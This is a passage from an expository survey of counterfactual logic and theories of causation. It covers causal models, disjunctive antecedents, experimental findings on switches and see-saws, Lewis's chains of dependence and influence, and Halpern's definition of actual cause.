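Halpern does not regard the lamps as a good model of causation, and he knows of no interesting real situation that needs a model with feedback but unique solutions. He notes that some equations in physics, such as those connecting pressure and volume, are circular, but that a recursive model may be able to capture any particular case once it includes time. The same seems true of the lamps. An electrician could presumably wire such a ring, and each lamp would then respond to the state of the others a moment earlier. A model with a separate variable for each lamp at each moment would have no feedback.

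Models with several solutions are less of a problem for Lewis, because several solutions can correspond to several nearest worlds. The philosopher Jiji Zhang proposed two conditions that a causal model must meet to fit Lewis's logic:

- **Solutions exist:** the equations have at least one solution after every intervention.
- **Solutions are conserved:** if some solution after setting X to x has Y = y, then every solution after setting both X to x and Y to y is also a solution after setting X alone.

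The condition that solutions are conserved corresponds to Lewis's principle that we may add to a supposition anything that might be so under it. Zhang proved that models meeting both conditions are exactly those that satisfy the counterparts of Lewis's axioms for interventions. But the lamp example meets both conditions, so they don't guarantee a matching ordering of worlds. If there is only one solution after each intervention, the second condition follows from composition.

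*A Characterization of Lewisian Causal Models* (Fang and Zhang, 2023) gives exact conditions for a causal model to be Lewisian. It keeps Zhang's two conditions, requires a single solution before any intervention, and adds a condition on cycles. If setting A allows a solution where B holds, setting B allows one where C holds, and setting C allows one where A holds, then setting A must also allow a solution where C holds. The same applies to longer cycles.

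Any ordering of worlds by nearness satisfies this condition. If B holds at a nearest A-world, the nearest B-worlds are at least as near as that world. Applying this from A to B, B to C and C back to A shows that the nearest A-worlds, B-worlds and C-worlds are all equally near. So a nearest C-world where A holds is also a nearest A-world. The lamps violate the condition, because setting lamp 1 to "on" turns on lamp 2, setting lamp 2 to "on" turns on lamp 3, and setting lamp 3 to "on" turns on lamp 1, but lamp 3 is off when we set lamp 1 to "on".

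If we also require exactly one solution after each intervention, Fang and Zhang's conditions pick out the models that fit Stalnaker's theory. These are the models with unique solutions and no cycle of counterfactual dependence, meaning no loop of variables in which each would have been different if the one before it had been different. Reversibility alone rules out only cycles of two variables.

This class is somewhat wider than the recursive models. Suppose Ann and Bob are hiking, and whoever has the map leads while the other follows. Ann's route depends on Bob's when Bob has the map, and Bob's depends on Ann's when Ann has it. No single ordering of the variables by dependence works in both contexts, so the model is not recursive by Halpern's definition. But neither context contains a cycle, so each has its own ordering of worlds. This seems to be a realistic case to which Halpern's doubts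 about feedback don't apply.

Fang and Zhang also describe a larger class of causal models, which they consider more natural. Its logic has only weak centering, so other worlds may be as near to the actual world as it is to itself. A related extension covers laws that leave the outcome open, so that a variable no longer has a function fixing its value. Barbero (2026) gives axioms for such models in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*.

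### Interventions on a running program

We can also intervene on a process instead of a set of equations. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, study programs that turn one state of the world into another. To evaluate A □→ C, we hold A true throughout the run, ignoring any instruction to change it, and check whether C is true whenever the program stops.

Their example has three people. Alf's neighbours, Bea and Cam, would each like to help him if he were in trouble, but not if the other is already helping. Each looks once to see whether the other is there, and if not, sets off without checking again. Compare two runs:

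- **Hold "Alf is in trouble" true:** Bea and Cam look at the same time, see nobody, and both go to help.
- **Hold "Alf is in trouble" and "Bea is going to help" true:** Cam sees Bea on her way and stays at home.

If Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both help, but if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going to help, Cam would not. This violates composition, which holds in every ordering and in every causal model with unique solutions.

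Ibeling and Icard axiomatise four classes of programs. For programs in general, they need only reflexivity, the rule of weaker consequents, elementary logic and this axiom:

- If A □→ (B ⊃ C) and A □→ B, then A □→ C.

For deterministic programs, they add the principle that if C might be true under A, then C would be true under A. This yields conditional excluded middle. For programs that always stop, they add the principle that whatever would be true under A might be true under A. If a program can run forever, every consequent is vacuously true when it does, much as every consequent is vacuously true for an impossible antecedent on Lewis's theory. Centering also fails, because a program may change the facts it starts from.

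Testing whether a sentence of this logic is satisfiable is NP-complete. But no algorithm can determine in general whether a might-counterfactual is true of a given program, because that would require determining whether the program ever halts.

As Ibeling and Icard acknowledge, the Alf example depends on an ambiguity about when Bea goes to help. When we suppose only that Alf is in trouble, Bea sets off after Cam has looked. When we also suppose that she goes, she sets off before he looks. With separate variables for the two times, we would be adding that she sets off before he looks, which is false under the original supposition, so composition would not apply.

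Ibeling and Icard reply that requiring explicit times everywhere is too strict, and that we sometimes don't know a program's internal order of events. An image generator might add clouds and a blue sky when we ask for a city, but no clouds when we ask for a city with a blue sky. That is a good reason to study the logic of such programs, but a weaker reason to give up composition for counterfactuals about the world, where we can usually say which time we mean.

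### What "nearest" means here

When a matching ordering exists, we can call an intervention's outcome the nearest world, but this is not nearness in the sense of overall resemblance. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, spells out the relevant sense using a method of revising probabilities that Lewis called imaging. Each world where the antecedent is false passes its probability to the nearest worlds where it is true. Pearl shows that interventions do the same if we adopt two rules:

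1. The nearest worlds are those that share everything the antecedent's variable doesn't affect, and all such worlds are equally near.
2. Equally near worlds divide the probability in proportion to what they already have.

Suppose that air pressure is equally likely to be low or high. Low pressure always brings a storm and high pressure never does. A barometer reads correctly nine times out of ten.

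| Pressure | Reading | Storm? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | yes | 0.45 |
| low | high | yes | 0.05 |
| high | low | no | 0.05 |
| high | high | no | 0.45 |

If we see a low reading, the probability of a storm is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. If we push the needle to "low", the probability of each world with a high reading moves to the world with a low reading and the same pressure. The low-pressure worlds still have a total probability of 0.5, so a storm is as likely as before.

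We have to know that the barometer doesn't affect the pressure before we can say which worlds are nearest, so Lewis can't use this ranking to explain causation. Stalnaker left the choice of ranking to context, so he can accept a causal model as a way to specify it. Halpern's theorem doesn't settle whether causal models or rankings come first, because it shows only that recursive equations and recursive orderings make the same sentences true.

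The equations also don't fix a complete ordering. In the forest fire model, I listed lightning before the match, but neither depends on the other, so we could list the match first. The two lists give orderings that agree about every intervention but disagree about what would have happened if the lightning or the match had been missing. With dry wood, the nearest such world lacks the match on one ordering and the lightning on the other.

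## What happens when a counterfactual contains "or", "not" or another counterfactual?

Halpern's match between equations and rankings covers only antecedents that set variables to particular values. English antecedents can be more complicated, and the word "or" causes trouble for rankings as well as for equations. Imagine that a farmer says after a poor harvest:

- If the weather had been good or the sun had grown cold, we would have had a huge crop.

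Luis Alonso-Ovalle used an example like this in 2009. We reject the sentence because nothing would have grown under a cold sun. But the sentence is true on both Lewis's theory and Stalnaker's, because good weather is a much smaller departure from the facts than a cold sun. The weather is therefore good in all the nearest worlds where the antecedent holds, and the crop is huge there.

### Simplification

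The farmer's sentence seems to entail that there would have been a huge crop if the sun had grown cold. The rule behind this inference is simplification of disjunctive antecedents:

- From (A or B) □→ C, infer both A □→ C and B □→ C.

Kit Fine objected in 1975 that nearest-world theories do not validate this rule. We could try adding it as an axiom, but then strengthening the antecedent comes back in any logic that lets us exchange equivalent antecedents, as Burgess's system, VC and C2 all do:

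1. Assume A □→ C.
2. A is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and not-B)". Exchanging the two gives ((A and B) or (A and not-B)) □→ C.
3. Simplification gives (A and B) □→ C.

So if a struck match would have lit, a match that was struck and soaked would have lit too. Choosing a special kind of ranking doesn't avoid this result because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, simplification holds without exception only if all accessible worlds are equally near, which makes the counterfactual a strict conditional.

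Simplification causes even more trouble for Stalnaker because he accepts conditional excluded middle. Suppose it is false that the match would have stayed unlit if I had struck it. By simplification, it is also false that it would have stayed unlit if I had struck it or thrown it in a lake. Conditional excluded middle then implies that it would have lit if I had struck it or thrown it in a lake, and simplification implies that it would have lit if I had thrown it in a lake.

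### Should we accept the rule?

Thomas McKay and Peter van Inwagen gave a well-known counterexample in 1977. Spain stayed out of the Second World War, but its government leaned towards the Axis, so this seems true:

- If Spain had joined the Allies or the Axis, it would have joined the Axis.

"If Spain had joined the Axis or the Allies, it would have joined the Axis" does not imply "If Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis." Nearest-world theories give the right result here, because Spain joins the Axis in all the nearest worlds where it joins either side.

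A defender of these theories can explain the farmer's sentence by what speakers take for granted. In Lewis's logic, (A or B) □→ C implies A □→ C given the premise that A might have been true if "A or B" had been. This follows from a general principle that we may add to a supposition anything that might be true if the supposition were. Someone who mentions A usually accepts the extra premise, so the inference seems valid. The sentence about Spain is incompatible with this premise, since it implies that Spain would not have joined the Allies.

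This works well for the Spain example, but Willow Starr noticed that adding a second "if" makes the sentence sound much worse, although it mentions the same two possibilities: "If Spain had joined the Allies or if Spain had joined the Axis, it would have joined the Axis."

Alonso-Ovalle proposed instead that "or" raises alternatives. We find the nearest worlds for each alternative separately and require the consequent to hold in all of them, which makes the farmer's sentence false. Strengthening the antecedent remains invalid, because "A" raises one alternative and "(A and B) or (A and not-B)" raises two, so we can no longer substitute one for the other. Fine also gave up this substitution in 2012, by interpreting an antecedent through the states that would make it true. Both proposals need a separate explanation of why the sentence about Spain sounds true. They also give up the idea that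 a proposition is just a set of worlds, since they treat equivalent antecedents differently even though these are true in the same worlds.

### The two switches

In *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018) tested whether people treat equivalent antecedents alike. Participants read about a hallway with a light and two switches, A and B. The light is on whenever the switches are in the same position. Both are now up, so the light is on.

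Each participant judged one of five counterfactuals, and also a check sentence, "If both switches were down, the light would be off", which is false. Of 2299 native speakers of American English, 38 per cent failed the check or some other requirement. These are the answers of the other 1425:

| Sentence | Answers | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If switch A was down, the light would be off. | 256 | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
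| If switch B was down, the light would be off. | 235 | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| If switch A or switch B was down, the light would be off. | 362 | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| If A and B were not both up, the light would be off. | 372 | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| If A and B were not both up, the light would be on. | 200 | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

"A or B is down" and "A and B are not both up" are equivalent if "or" includes the case where both are down. When Ciardelli and colleagues showed people a picture with both switches down, 81 per cent accepted "A or B is down" and 91 per cent accepted "A and B are not both up". So at most a minority took "or" to mean "exactly one", too few to explain the gap between 69 and 22 per cent. Difficulty in understanding "not both up" doesn't explain it either. With a different circuit, in which the light is on only when both switches are up, 85 per cent agreed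 that it would be off if they were not both up.

People judged the sentences with the two equivalent antecedents differently, which is evidence against treating those antecedents as interchangeable and is what we would expect if "or" raises alternatives. But alternatives don't explain why so few people accepted the sentence with "not both up", and that low acceptance is a problem for every similarity ordering. Suppose that the light would be off if A was down, and also if B was down. By the "or" axiom, it would then be off if at least one of them was down, that is, if they were not both up.

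The axiom holds for every ranking, even one that leaves some worlds incomparable, and for Kratzer's premise sets. Making the world with both switches down one of the nearest doesn't help, because it would then also be one of the nearest worlds where A is down. The light is on in that world, so "If A was down, the light would be off" would be false.

Ciardelli and colleagues reject the possible reply that each antecedent brings its own ranking. They argue that without an account of how antecedents change the ranking, we could never assume that two counterfactuals share a context, so we could never test the theory. Charles Cross had also shown that a theory with a separate ranking for each antecedent has no more logical content than a selection function with almost no conditions on it.

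### Background instead of nearness

Ciardelli and colleagues give up the requirement that the change be as small as possible. Their rule starts from a causal model and works as follows:

1. Find every largest set of actual facts that is consistent with the antecedent. A fact missing from any of these sets helps to make the antecedent false.
2. Set aside those facts and everything that causally depends on them.
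3. Keep all the other facts as background.
4. Check whether the consequent holds in every world where the antecedent, the background and the causal laws all hold.

A and B are both up, and the light is on. Suppose that A is down. The only fact that makes this false is that A is up, so we set that fact aside along with the state of the light. B stays up, so the light is off.

Now suppose that the switches are not both up. We could keep "A is up" or "B is up" but not both, so each is missing from one of the largest sets. We therefore set both aside, which leaves nothing as background. The light is off in the worlds where only one switch is down and on in the world where both are, so neither "off" nor "on" follows. For the sentence with "or", we apply the rule to each alternative separately, and the light is off in both cases.

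Keeping every permitted fact is only a default. About a third of participants called even the simple sentences indeterminate, perhaps because they were thinking about the circuit in general and held no facts fixed. Order also affected the answers: 80 per cent of participants who judged "If A was down, the light would be off" before the check sentence accepted it, compared with 53 per cent of those who judged it afterwards. The check sentence raises the possibility that both switches move, and this possibility seems to stay open, much as in the reversed Sobel sequences.

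Ciardelli and colleagues present the rule as a non-circular definition of Goodman's "cotenable". This is fair as long as the dependencies in the causal model do not rest on counterfactuals. The rule also explains an inference that doesn't involve "or". If Ford would not have become President had Nixon and Agnew not both resigned, then he would not have become President had Nixon not resigned. When we suppose that they did not both resign, we set aside both resignations, but when we suppose that Nixon did not resign, we set aside only his. We therefore check more worlds for the first supposition, including all those we check for the second.

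### Is it the word "not"?

Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg, in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, repeated the experiment with an easier story. Twins called Arthur and Bill are both on the left of a see-saw, which balances when they are on opposite sides. Participants accepted "If Arthur or Bill were on the right, the see-saw would be balanced" much more often than the sentence with "not both on the left". This replicates the difference in judgments between counterfactuals with equivalent antecedents. Of the participants who judged a check sentence, 98 per cent got it right.

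But "If Arthur or Bill were not on the left" did about as badly as "not both on the left". Even "If Arthur was not on the left" did worse than "If Arthur was on the right", although left and right are the only places Arthur can be. Participants also picked the pictures that showed how things would look if the antecedent were true. About 11 per cent included the picture with both twins on the right when one twin was described as "on the right", compared with about half for "not on the left" and about three quarters for "not both on the left".

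Romoli and colleagues conclude that "not" raises alternatives too, and that the question under discussion determines which ones. If the question is where each twin is, "Arthur is not on the left" has two alternatives, one with Bill on the left and one with Bill on the right. The see-saw is unbalanced in the second, so the counterfactual is false. On this account, people reject the premises of the argument against rankings when they contain "not", and we can still use the nearest worlds for each alternative.

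The two sets of data conflict on one point. When Ciardelli and colleagues replaced "down" with "not up", 75 and 65 per cent still accepted the simple sentences. But the researchers had to discard 72 per cent of the answers in that test, so the see-saw data seem more reliable. Even there, people treated "not both on the left" differently from "not on the left", so negation alone may not explain all the results.

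Katrin Schulz's follow-up experiment, which Romoli and colleagues also discuss, is a problem for the background rule of Ciardelli and colleagues. In the experiment, switch A is up, B is down and the power is off. Schulz asked whether it was true or false that the light would still be off if the power were on and the switches were not both up, and 59 per cent answered "false". The switches already are not both up, so only the lack of power makes the antecedent false. By the background rule, both switches should therefore stay where they are and the light should be off. Rankings of worlds seem to give the same answer. People apparently considered moving the switches just because the antecedent mentioned them.

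Dean McHugh and Tomasz Klochowicz found something similar in 2024, in an experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Two switches, A and B, can each be up, neutral or down, and a light is on if A is neutral and B is not down. Currently, A is neutral and B is down. If B were not down, neither switch would be down, and if neither were down, B would not be down. By Stalnaker's uniformity condition, the two antecedents should therefore have the same consequences. But people were much more willing to agree that the light would be on if B were not down than if neither switch were down. The result is also hard to explain by appeal to "not", because both antecedents are negative.

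It now seems fairly clear that people do not treat logically equivalent antecedents alike. Whether similarity rankings of worlds also fail depends on what "not" contributes to a sentence's meaning, and no account so far easily fits all the experimental results.

### Interventions with "or"

An intervention sets a particular variable to a particular value, but an antecedent like "if switch A or switch B was down" doesn't specify which variable to set. In *Complex antecedents in causal counterfactuals*, Lassiter argues that Pearl's omission of such sentences may be harmless in some kinds of modelling, but is unacceptable in a theory meant to compete with similarity semantics as an account of language.

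Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, fills the gap by intervening to produce, in turn, each state that would make the antecedent true. The counterfactual is true if the consequent holds after every intervention. Any state that makes A true also makes "A or B" true, so simplification holds.

Exchange fails in the forest with wet wood, where a fire needs both lightning and a match. Suppose the arsonist dropped a match but there was no lightning. If lightning had struck, there would have been a fire, because the match would still be there. The antecedent "if lightning had struck with a match or without one" is equivalent to "if lightning had struck", but it makes the counterfactual false because one of its states removes the match. Briggs also gives complete axioms for the resulting logic.

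*Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents* (Rosella and Sprenger 2023) uses the same states to assign probabilities. It takes the probability of (A or B) □→ C to be a weighted average of the probabilities of C in the models that result from the different interventions. Günther's *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models* adds "or" to Halpern and Pearl's models to allow for causes of the form "A or B".

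Pearl treats "or" as part of an action, such as "give the patient drug A or drug B". He again uses imaging, which moves probability to the nearest worlds where the antecedent is true. Suppose 30 per cent of patients take drug A, 10 per cent take drug B and 60 per cent take neither, and nothing else affects who takes what. Eighty per cent of those who take A recover, as do 40 per cent of those who take B.

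1. The worlds where the patient takes neither drug pass on their probability in proportion to what the A-worlds and B-worlds already have, which is 3 to 1. So 0.45 goes to drug A and 0.15 to drug B.
2. Drug A now has probability 0.75 and drug B has 0.25.
3. The probability of recovery is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

If we had divided the 0.6 equally, the answer would have been 0.64. Pearl shows that every rule for dividing it corresponds to a policy that chooses among the actions with particular probabilities. To evaluate "A or B" as an action, we therefore need to know how someone would choose between A and B, which the word "or" doesn't specify.

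*Interventionist Counterfactuals on Causal Teams* (Barbero and Sandu, 2019) evaluates sentences on a causal team, which consists of the equations and a set of assignments of values to the variables. Each assignment is a state the system might be in, for all we know. To evaluate a counterfactual, we intervene on all the assignments at once. A sentence with "or" holds if we can divide the team into two parts so that one side of the "or" holds in the first part and the other side holds in the second.

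Suppose we can see that switch A is up but can't see B. The team then has two assignments, one with B up and one with B down. Setting A to "down" turns the light off in the first and on in the second. So neither "if A were down, the light would be off" nor "if A were down, the light would be on" holds of the team. But their disjunction does hold, because the first counterfactual is true in one assignment and the second is true in the other. Stalnaker's supervaluations gave the same pattern for Bizet and Verdi.

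Barbero and Sandu define interventions only for antecedents built with "and", so their definition doesn't settle whether simplification is valid, that is, whether "if A or B, then C" implies both "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". In their framework, as in Pearl's three steps, we can account for evidence before we intervene, by discarding the assignments that don't fit the evidence.

### A counterfactual inside another

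Briggs also found that modus ponens can fail when the consequent is itself a counterfactual. Suppose that a captain orders a soldier to shoot a prisoner. The soldier always obeys and never misses. The soldier shoots and the prisoner dies. Let O be 1 if the captain gives the order, S be 1 if the soldier shoots, and D be 1 if the prisoner dies. The equations are S = O and D = S. Consider this argument:

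1. If the soldier had shot, then even if the captain had not given the order, the prisoner would have died.
2. The soldier did shoot.
3. So if the captain had not given the order, the prisoner would have died.

To evaluate sentence 1, we replace S = O with S = 1, then set O to 0 in the new model. S is still 1, so D = 1 and the sentence is true. Sentence 2 is also true. To evaluate sentence 3, we set O to 0 in the original model. Then S = 0 and D = 0, so the sentence is false.

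Setting S to 1 changes no values, because S was already 1, but it removes the soldier's dependence on the captain. On Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories, a true antecedent can't have this effect. The soldier actually shot, so the nearest world where the soldier shoots is the actual world, and there the prisoner would have lived if the captain had given no order. Sentence 1 is therefore false. In causal models, modus ponens is valid when the consequent contains no counterfactual, because an intervention that changes no values can't change whether such a consequent is true.

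Sentence 1 does sound true, though. We naturally hear it as "if the soldier had shot and the captain had not given the order, the prisoner would have died". Import-export is the principle that A □→ (B □→ C) and (A and B) □→ C are equivalent. It holds in a recursive model for interventions on different variables because, as Barbero and Sandu prove, setting one and then the other has the same result as setting both together.

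We can't have both principles in full generality. In 1981, Allan Gibbard proved that they reduce the conditional to the material conditional, given classical logic and the rule that if A entails C, then A □→ C is valid:

1. Assume A ⊃ C.
2. "A ⊃ C" and A together entail C, so ((A ⊃ C) and A) □→ C.
3. Import-export gives (A ⊃ C) □→ (A □→ C).
4. Modus ponens, applied to the first and third steps, gives A □→ C.

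Modus ponens also takes us from A □→ C to A ⊃ C, so the two would be equivalent. Lewis and Stalnaker avoid this by rejecting import-export, and Paolo Santorio has given independent evidence against it. In his example, a game-show host tosses a coin to choose between the low numbers 1 to 3 and the high numbers 4 to 6, then picks a number at random from that group. The host picks 1. The counterfactual "if the host had picked 5, then if they had picked an even number instead, it would have been 4" seems to have a 50 per cent chance of being true, because the host would have been choosing from the high numbers. But import-export would combine its antecedents into "if the host had picked 5 and an even number", which makes no sense. This reading backtracks from the number to the coin, so an intervention on the number wouldn't produce it.

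Santorio's example shows that we do not always read nested counterfactuals as having a joint antecedent, but it doesn't settle how to read the one about the soldier. Fisher (2017), in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*, replies to Briggs's counterexample and argues that a strictly interventionist theory is too limited. Stern (2021), in *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds*, keeps the causal models but replaces nearness with a revised version of a semantics by Vann McGee, who had questioned modus ponens for indicatives in 1985.

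## When does counterfactual dependence amount to causation?

One of the main reasons philosophers want a theory of counterfactuals is to explain causation. In 1748, David Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where "if the first object had not been ...". He offered this as a rewording of his better-known definition, on which causes regularly come before effects of the same kind, but the two definitions differ. A falling barometer regularly comes before a storm, yet there would still have been a storm if the barometer had been broken. Hume's successors mostly developed the idea of regularity, partly because nobody had a clear account of counterfactuals. Lewis (1973) argued in *Causation* that the nearest-worlds theory provided one.

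### Causal dependence

Lewis started with a relation between two distinct events, c and e. Event e depends causally on c if both of these are true:

1. If c had occurred, e would have occurred.
2. If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred.

If c and e both occurred, centering makes "if c had occurred, e would have occurred" true, so e causally depends on c exactly when e would not have occurred without c. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Lewis held that causal dependence between actual events is always enough for causation.

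The events have to be distinct because some dependence isn't causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) points out that you would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" is part of writing "Larry" and doesn't cause it.

The counterfactuals also must not backtrack from effects to their causes. Suppose that low air pressure makes a barometer fall and then brings a storm. If we backtracked, we would reason that if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would not have been low, and so there would have been no storm. The barometer's fall would then count as a cause of the storm. Lewis replied that if the barometer had not fallen, it would have been malfunctioning, because a fault in something so small and delicate is a lesser departure from the facts than a change in the weather. Elga's egg casts doubt on Lewis's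 explanation of why we don't backtrack, but the definition of causal dependence requires only that we don't.

Even with these restrictions, the but-for test counts a great many things as causes. If a gardener fails to water my flowers and they die, his failure is a cause of their death. But the flowers would also have survived if the Queen had watered them, so by this test her failure to water them is a cause too. Lewis accepted such results, holding that something can be a cause even when it is pointless to mention it.

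### A backup that never fires

Causes can also fail the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two assassins, A and B, who both take aim at a dictator. A shoots and kills him. B sees A pull the trigger and holds his fire. A's taking aim caused the death, but if A had not taken aim, B would have shot the dictator. So the death does not depend on A's taking aim or on B's.

Philosophers call this preemption, because the actual cause gets in ahead of a backup. Lewis dealt with it by defining causation as a chain of dependence. Event c causes event e if there is a series of actual events, starting with c and ending with e, in which each depends causally on the one before. Here the chain has two links:

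- **From aim to bullet:** if A had not taken aim, her bullet would not have been in mid-air.
- **From bullet to death:** if her bullet had not been in mid-air, the dictator would have survived, because by then B had already decided not to fire.

The second link relies on the ban on backtracking. Without the ban, we could reason that if there had been no bullet, A would never have taken aim, and so B would have fired. There is no similar chain from B's taking aim, since nothing it led to made any difference to the death.

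Defining causation by chains of dependence makes it transitive, so that if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. This result is doubtful. In an example by Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on unhurt. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to walk on. It follows that the boulder caused him to walk on, which sounds wrong. Lewis accepted this conclusion. He thought that boulders generally stop hikers, and that we confuse this general tendency with what happened in the particular case. He also noted that historians trace events back link by link without checking whether the last event depended on the first.

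### Suzy and Billy

A chain of counterfactual dependence does not help if the backup cause is cut off only at the very end. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's rock then flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not, but if Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle.

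We can look for an event in between, as we did with the assassin's bullet. Suzy's rock was in mid-air because she threw it, but the shattering doesn't depend on her rock being in mid-air, because Billy's rock would have broken the glass anyway. The same is true of every later stage up to the moment her rock touches the glass. In the assassin case, B had dropped out before A's bullet arrived, but here Billy's rock is still on its way. Lewis called such cases late preemption.

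An obvious response is that without Suzy's throw the bottle would have shattered a moment later, which would have been a different event. Lewis rejected this because we normally think that the same event could have happened slightly later. Treating the two shatterings as different events would also commit us to too many causes. If poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim would have died earlier without his dinner, so the dinner would be a cause of his death.

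In 1986, Lewis tried another solution. If Billy were absent, the shattering would depend on Suzy's throw. The process from her hand to the bottle is the same whether or not Billy is there, so Lewis counted it as causal in both cases. He later gave up this solution because of an example by Bas van Fraassen. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. Soldiers obey the senior officer, so the major's order is the cause. But the process from the sergeant's shout to the soldiers' advance may be just like one in which the sergeant shouts alone, and Lewis's solution would then wrongly count the sergeant's order as a cause too.

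### Causation as influence

In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) extended his account to consider when and how the effect would have occurred, as well as whether it would have. An alteration of an event is an exact way it could have gone, including its time and manner. Roughly, c influences e if many small alterations of c would have led to correspondingly different alterations of e. On this account, c causes e if a chain of influence runs from c to e.

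If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, thrown a little sooner, or aimed at the bottle's neck, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. So Suzy's throw is much more of a cause than Billy's. The major's order is more of a cause than the sergeant's for the same reason, since the soldiers would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!"

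Lewis still needed the chain for cases like Harry Frankfurt's. A neuroscientist wants Jones to do something, predicts from his brain that he will, and does nothing. If she had predicted otherwise, she would have taken control of his brain. Jones's initial brain state caused what he did, but no alteration of it would have changed the outcome. The chain has to run through a later time, when Jones is about to act and the neuroscientist has decided to leave him alone. Philosophers still argue over such cases, as in Jovanović (2025), *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*.

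Schaffer (2001) argued in *Causation, influence, and effluence* that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. In his example, Vic is covered with electrodes. Pam is in a room with a single button, and Bob is in a room with a huge switchboard. Pam presses the button, Bob just watches, and Vic gets a shock.

Pam clearly caused the shock, but she has very little influence on it. The shock would be the same whether she pressed the button with a finger, a thumb or her nose. She could have changed its timing, but Schaffer removes most of this influence too by adding that her button only started working at the moment she pressed it, and that Bob would have stepped in if she had waited another millisecond. Bob only watches, but he could have changed the shock in countless ways with a flick of his hand, so his watching has a great deal of influence.

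Lewis could reply that flicking a switch is too distant an alteration of Bob's watching. Schaffer answers that we can replace the switches with motion detectors, so Bob need only raise a hand or stick out his tongue. This objection seems serious to me, because any standard of distance that excludes Bob's small movements should also exclude the comparison with Pam not pressing. Schaffer suggests that Lewis left out the physical process leading to Vic, which started at Pam's hand, not Bob's.

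### Halpern's definition

Causal models can represent the steps of such a process as variables. Halpern and Pearl first used them to define causes in 2001, and revised the definition in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. Take a recursive model, a context, and a candidate cause, which consists of one or more inner variables having certain values. The candidate is an actual cause of an effect if it meets three conditions:

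- **Actuality (AC1):** the candidate cause and the effect both hold in the context.
- **Dependence with some facts held fixed (AC2):** there is a set W of other inner variables, possibly empty, such that if we set the candidate's variables to some other values and hold every variable in W at its actual value, the effect does not occur.
- **Minimality (AC3):** no smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions.

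If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single variable that passes this test is a cause. Minimality keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The obvious model of the rock throwing has three inner variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = max(ST, BT). It has the same form as the model of the dry forest, where lightning or a match is enough for a fire. Suzy and Billy have identical roles in it, so it can't be used to show that only Suzy's throw was a cause. On Halpern's definition, neither throw is a cause in this model, but the two together are.

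We therefore add SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle). The equations are:

- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise BH = 0
- BS = max(SH, BH)

The context makes both of them throw. The table shows what happens under different interventions.

| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
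| Set ST to 0 and hold BH at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set BT to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Suzy does not throw, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, so we may hold BH at 0. The bottle then stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because setting BT to 0 changes no other variable, and the bottle shatters whichever variables we hold at their actual values. The bottle would survive if we also set SH to 0, but AC2 forbids this because Suzy's rock did hit.

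Holding BH at 0 is strange because Billy's accurate rock is heading for an intact bottle and somehow fails to hit it. Halpern justifies it on the grounds that when we argue that Suzy broke the bottle, we point out that her rock hit it and Billy's didn't. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass 2025) gives another reason to hold facts fixed. Suppose that gender affects a lender's decision both through salary and through prejudice about who repays loans. To find only the effect through salary, we change gender and hold the lender's view of the applicant's reliability at its actual value.

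The earlier versions of the definition let us set variables in W, within limits, to values they did not actually have, which led to odd results. Suppose Ann loads Bob's gun, Bob doesn't shoot, and Carl shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the 2001 definition, Ann's loading Bob's gun counts as a cause of the death, because we can suppose that Bob shot and Carl did not. The 2015 definition rules this out.

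Halpern's definition handles the case of the hiker better than Lewis's because it doesn't make causation transitive. A boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused him to walk on, since otherwise the boulder would have struck him. Lewis's definition therefore implies that the boulder caused him to walk on. On Halpern's definition it didn't, because without the boulder he would have walked on whether or not we hold his ducking fixed.

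### Where the definition needs help

Halpern discusses a case that all three versions get wrong. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so all three count the antidote as a cause of survival. Yet without the antidote there would have been no poison and no danger. Halpern thinks we need to add judgements about which situations are normal.

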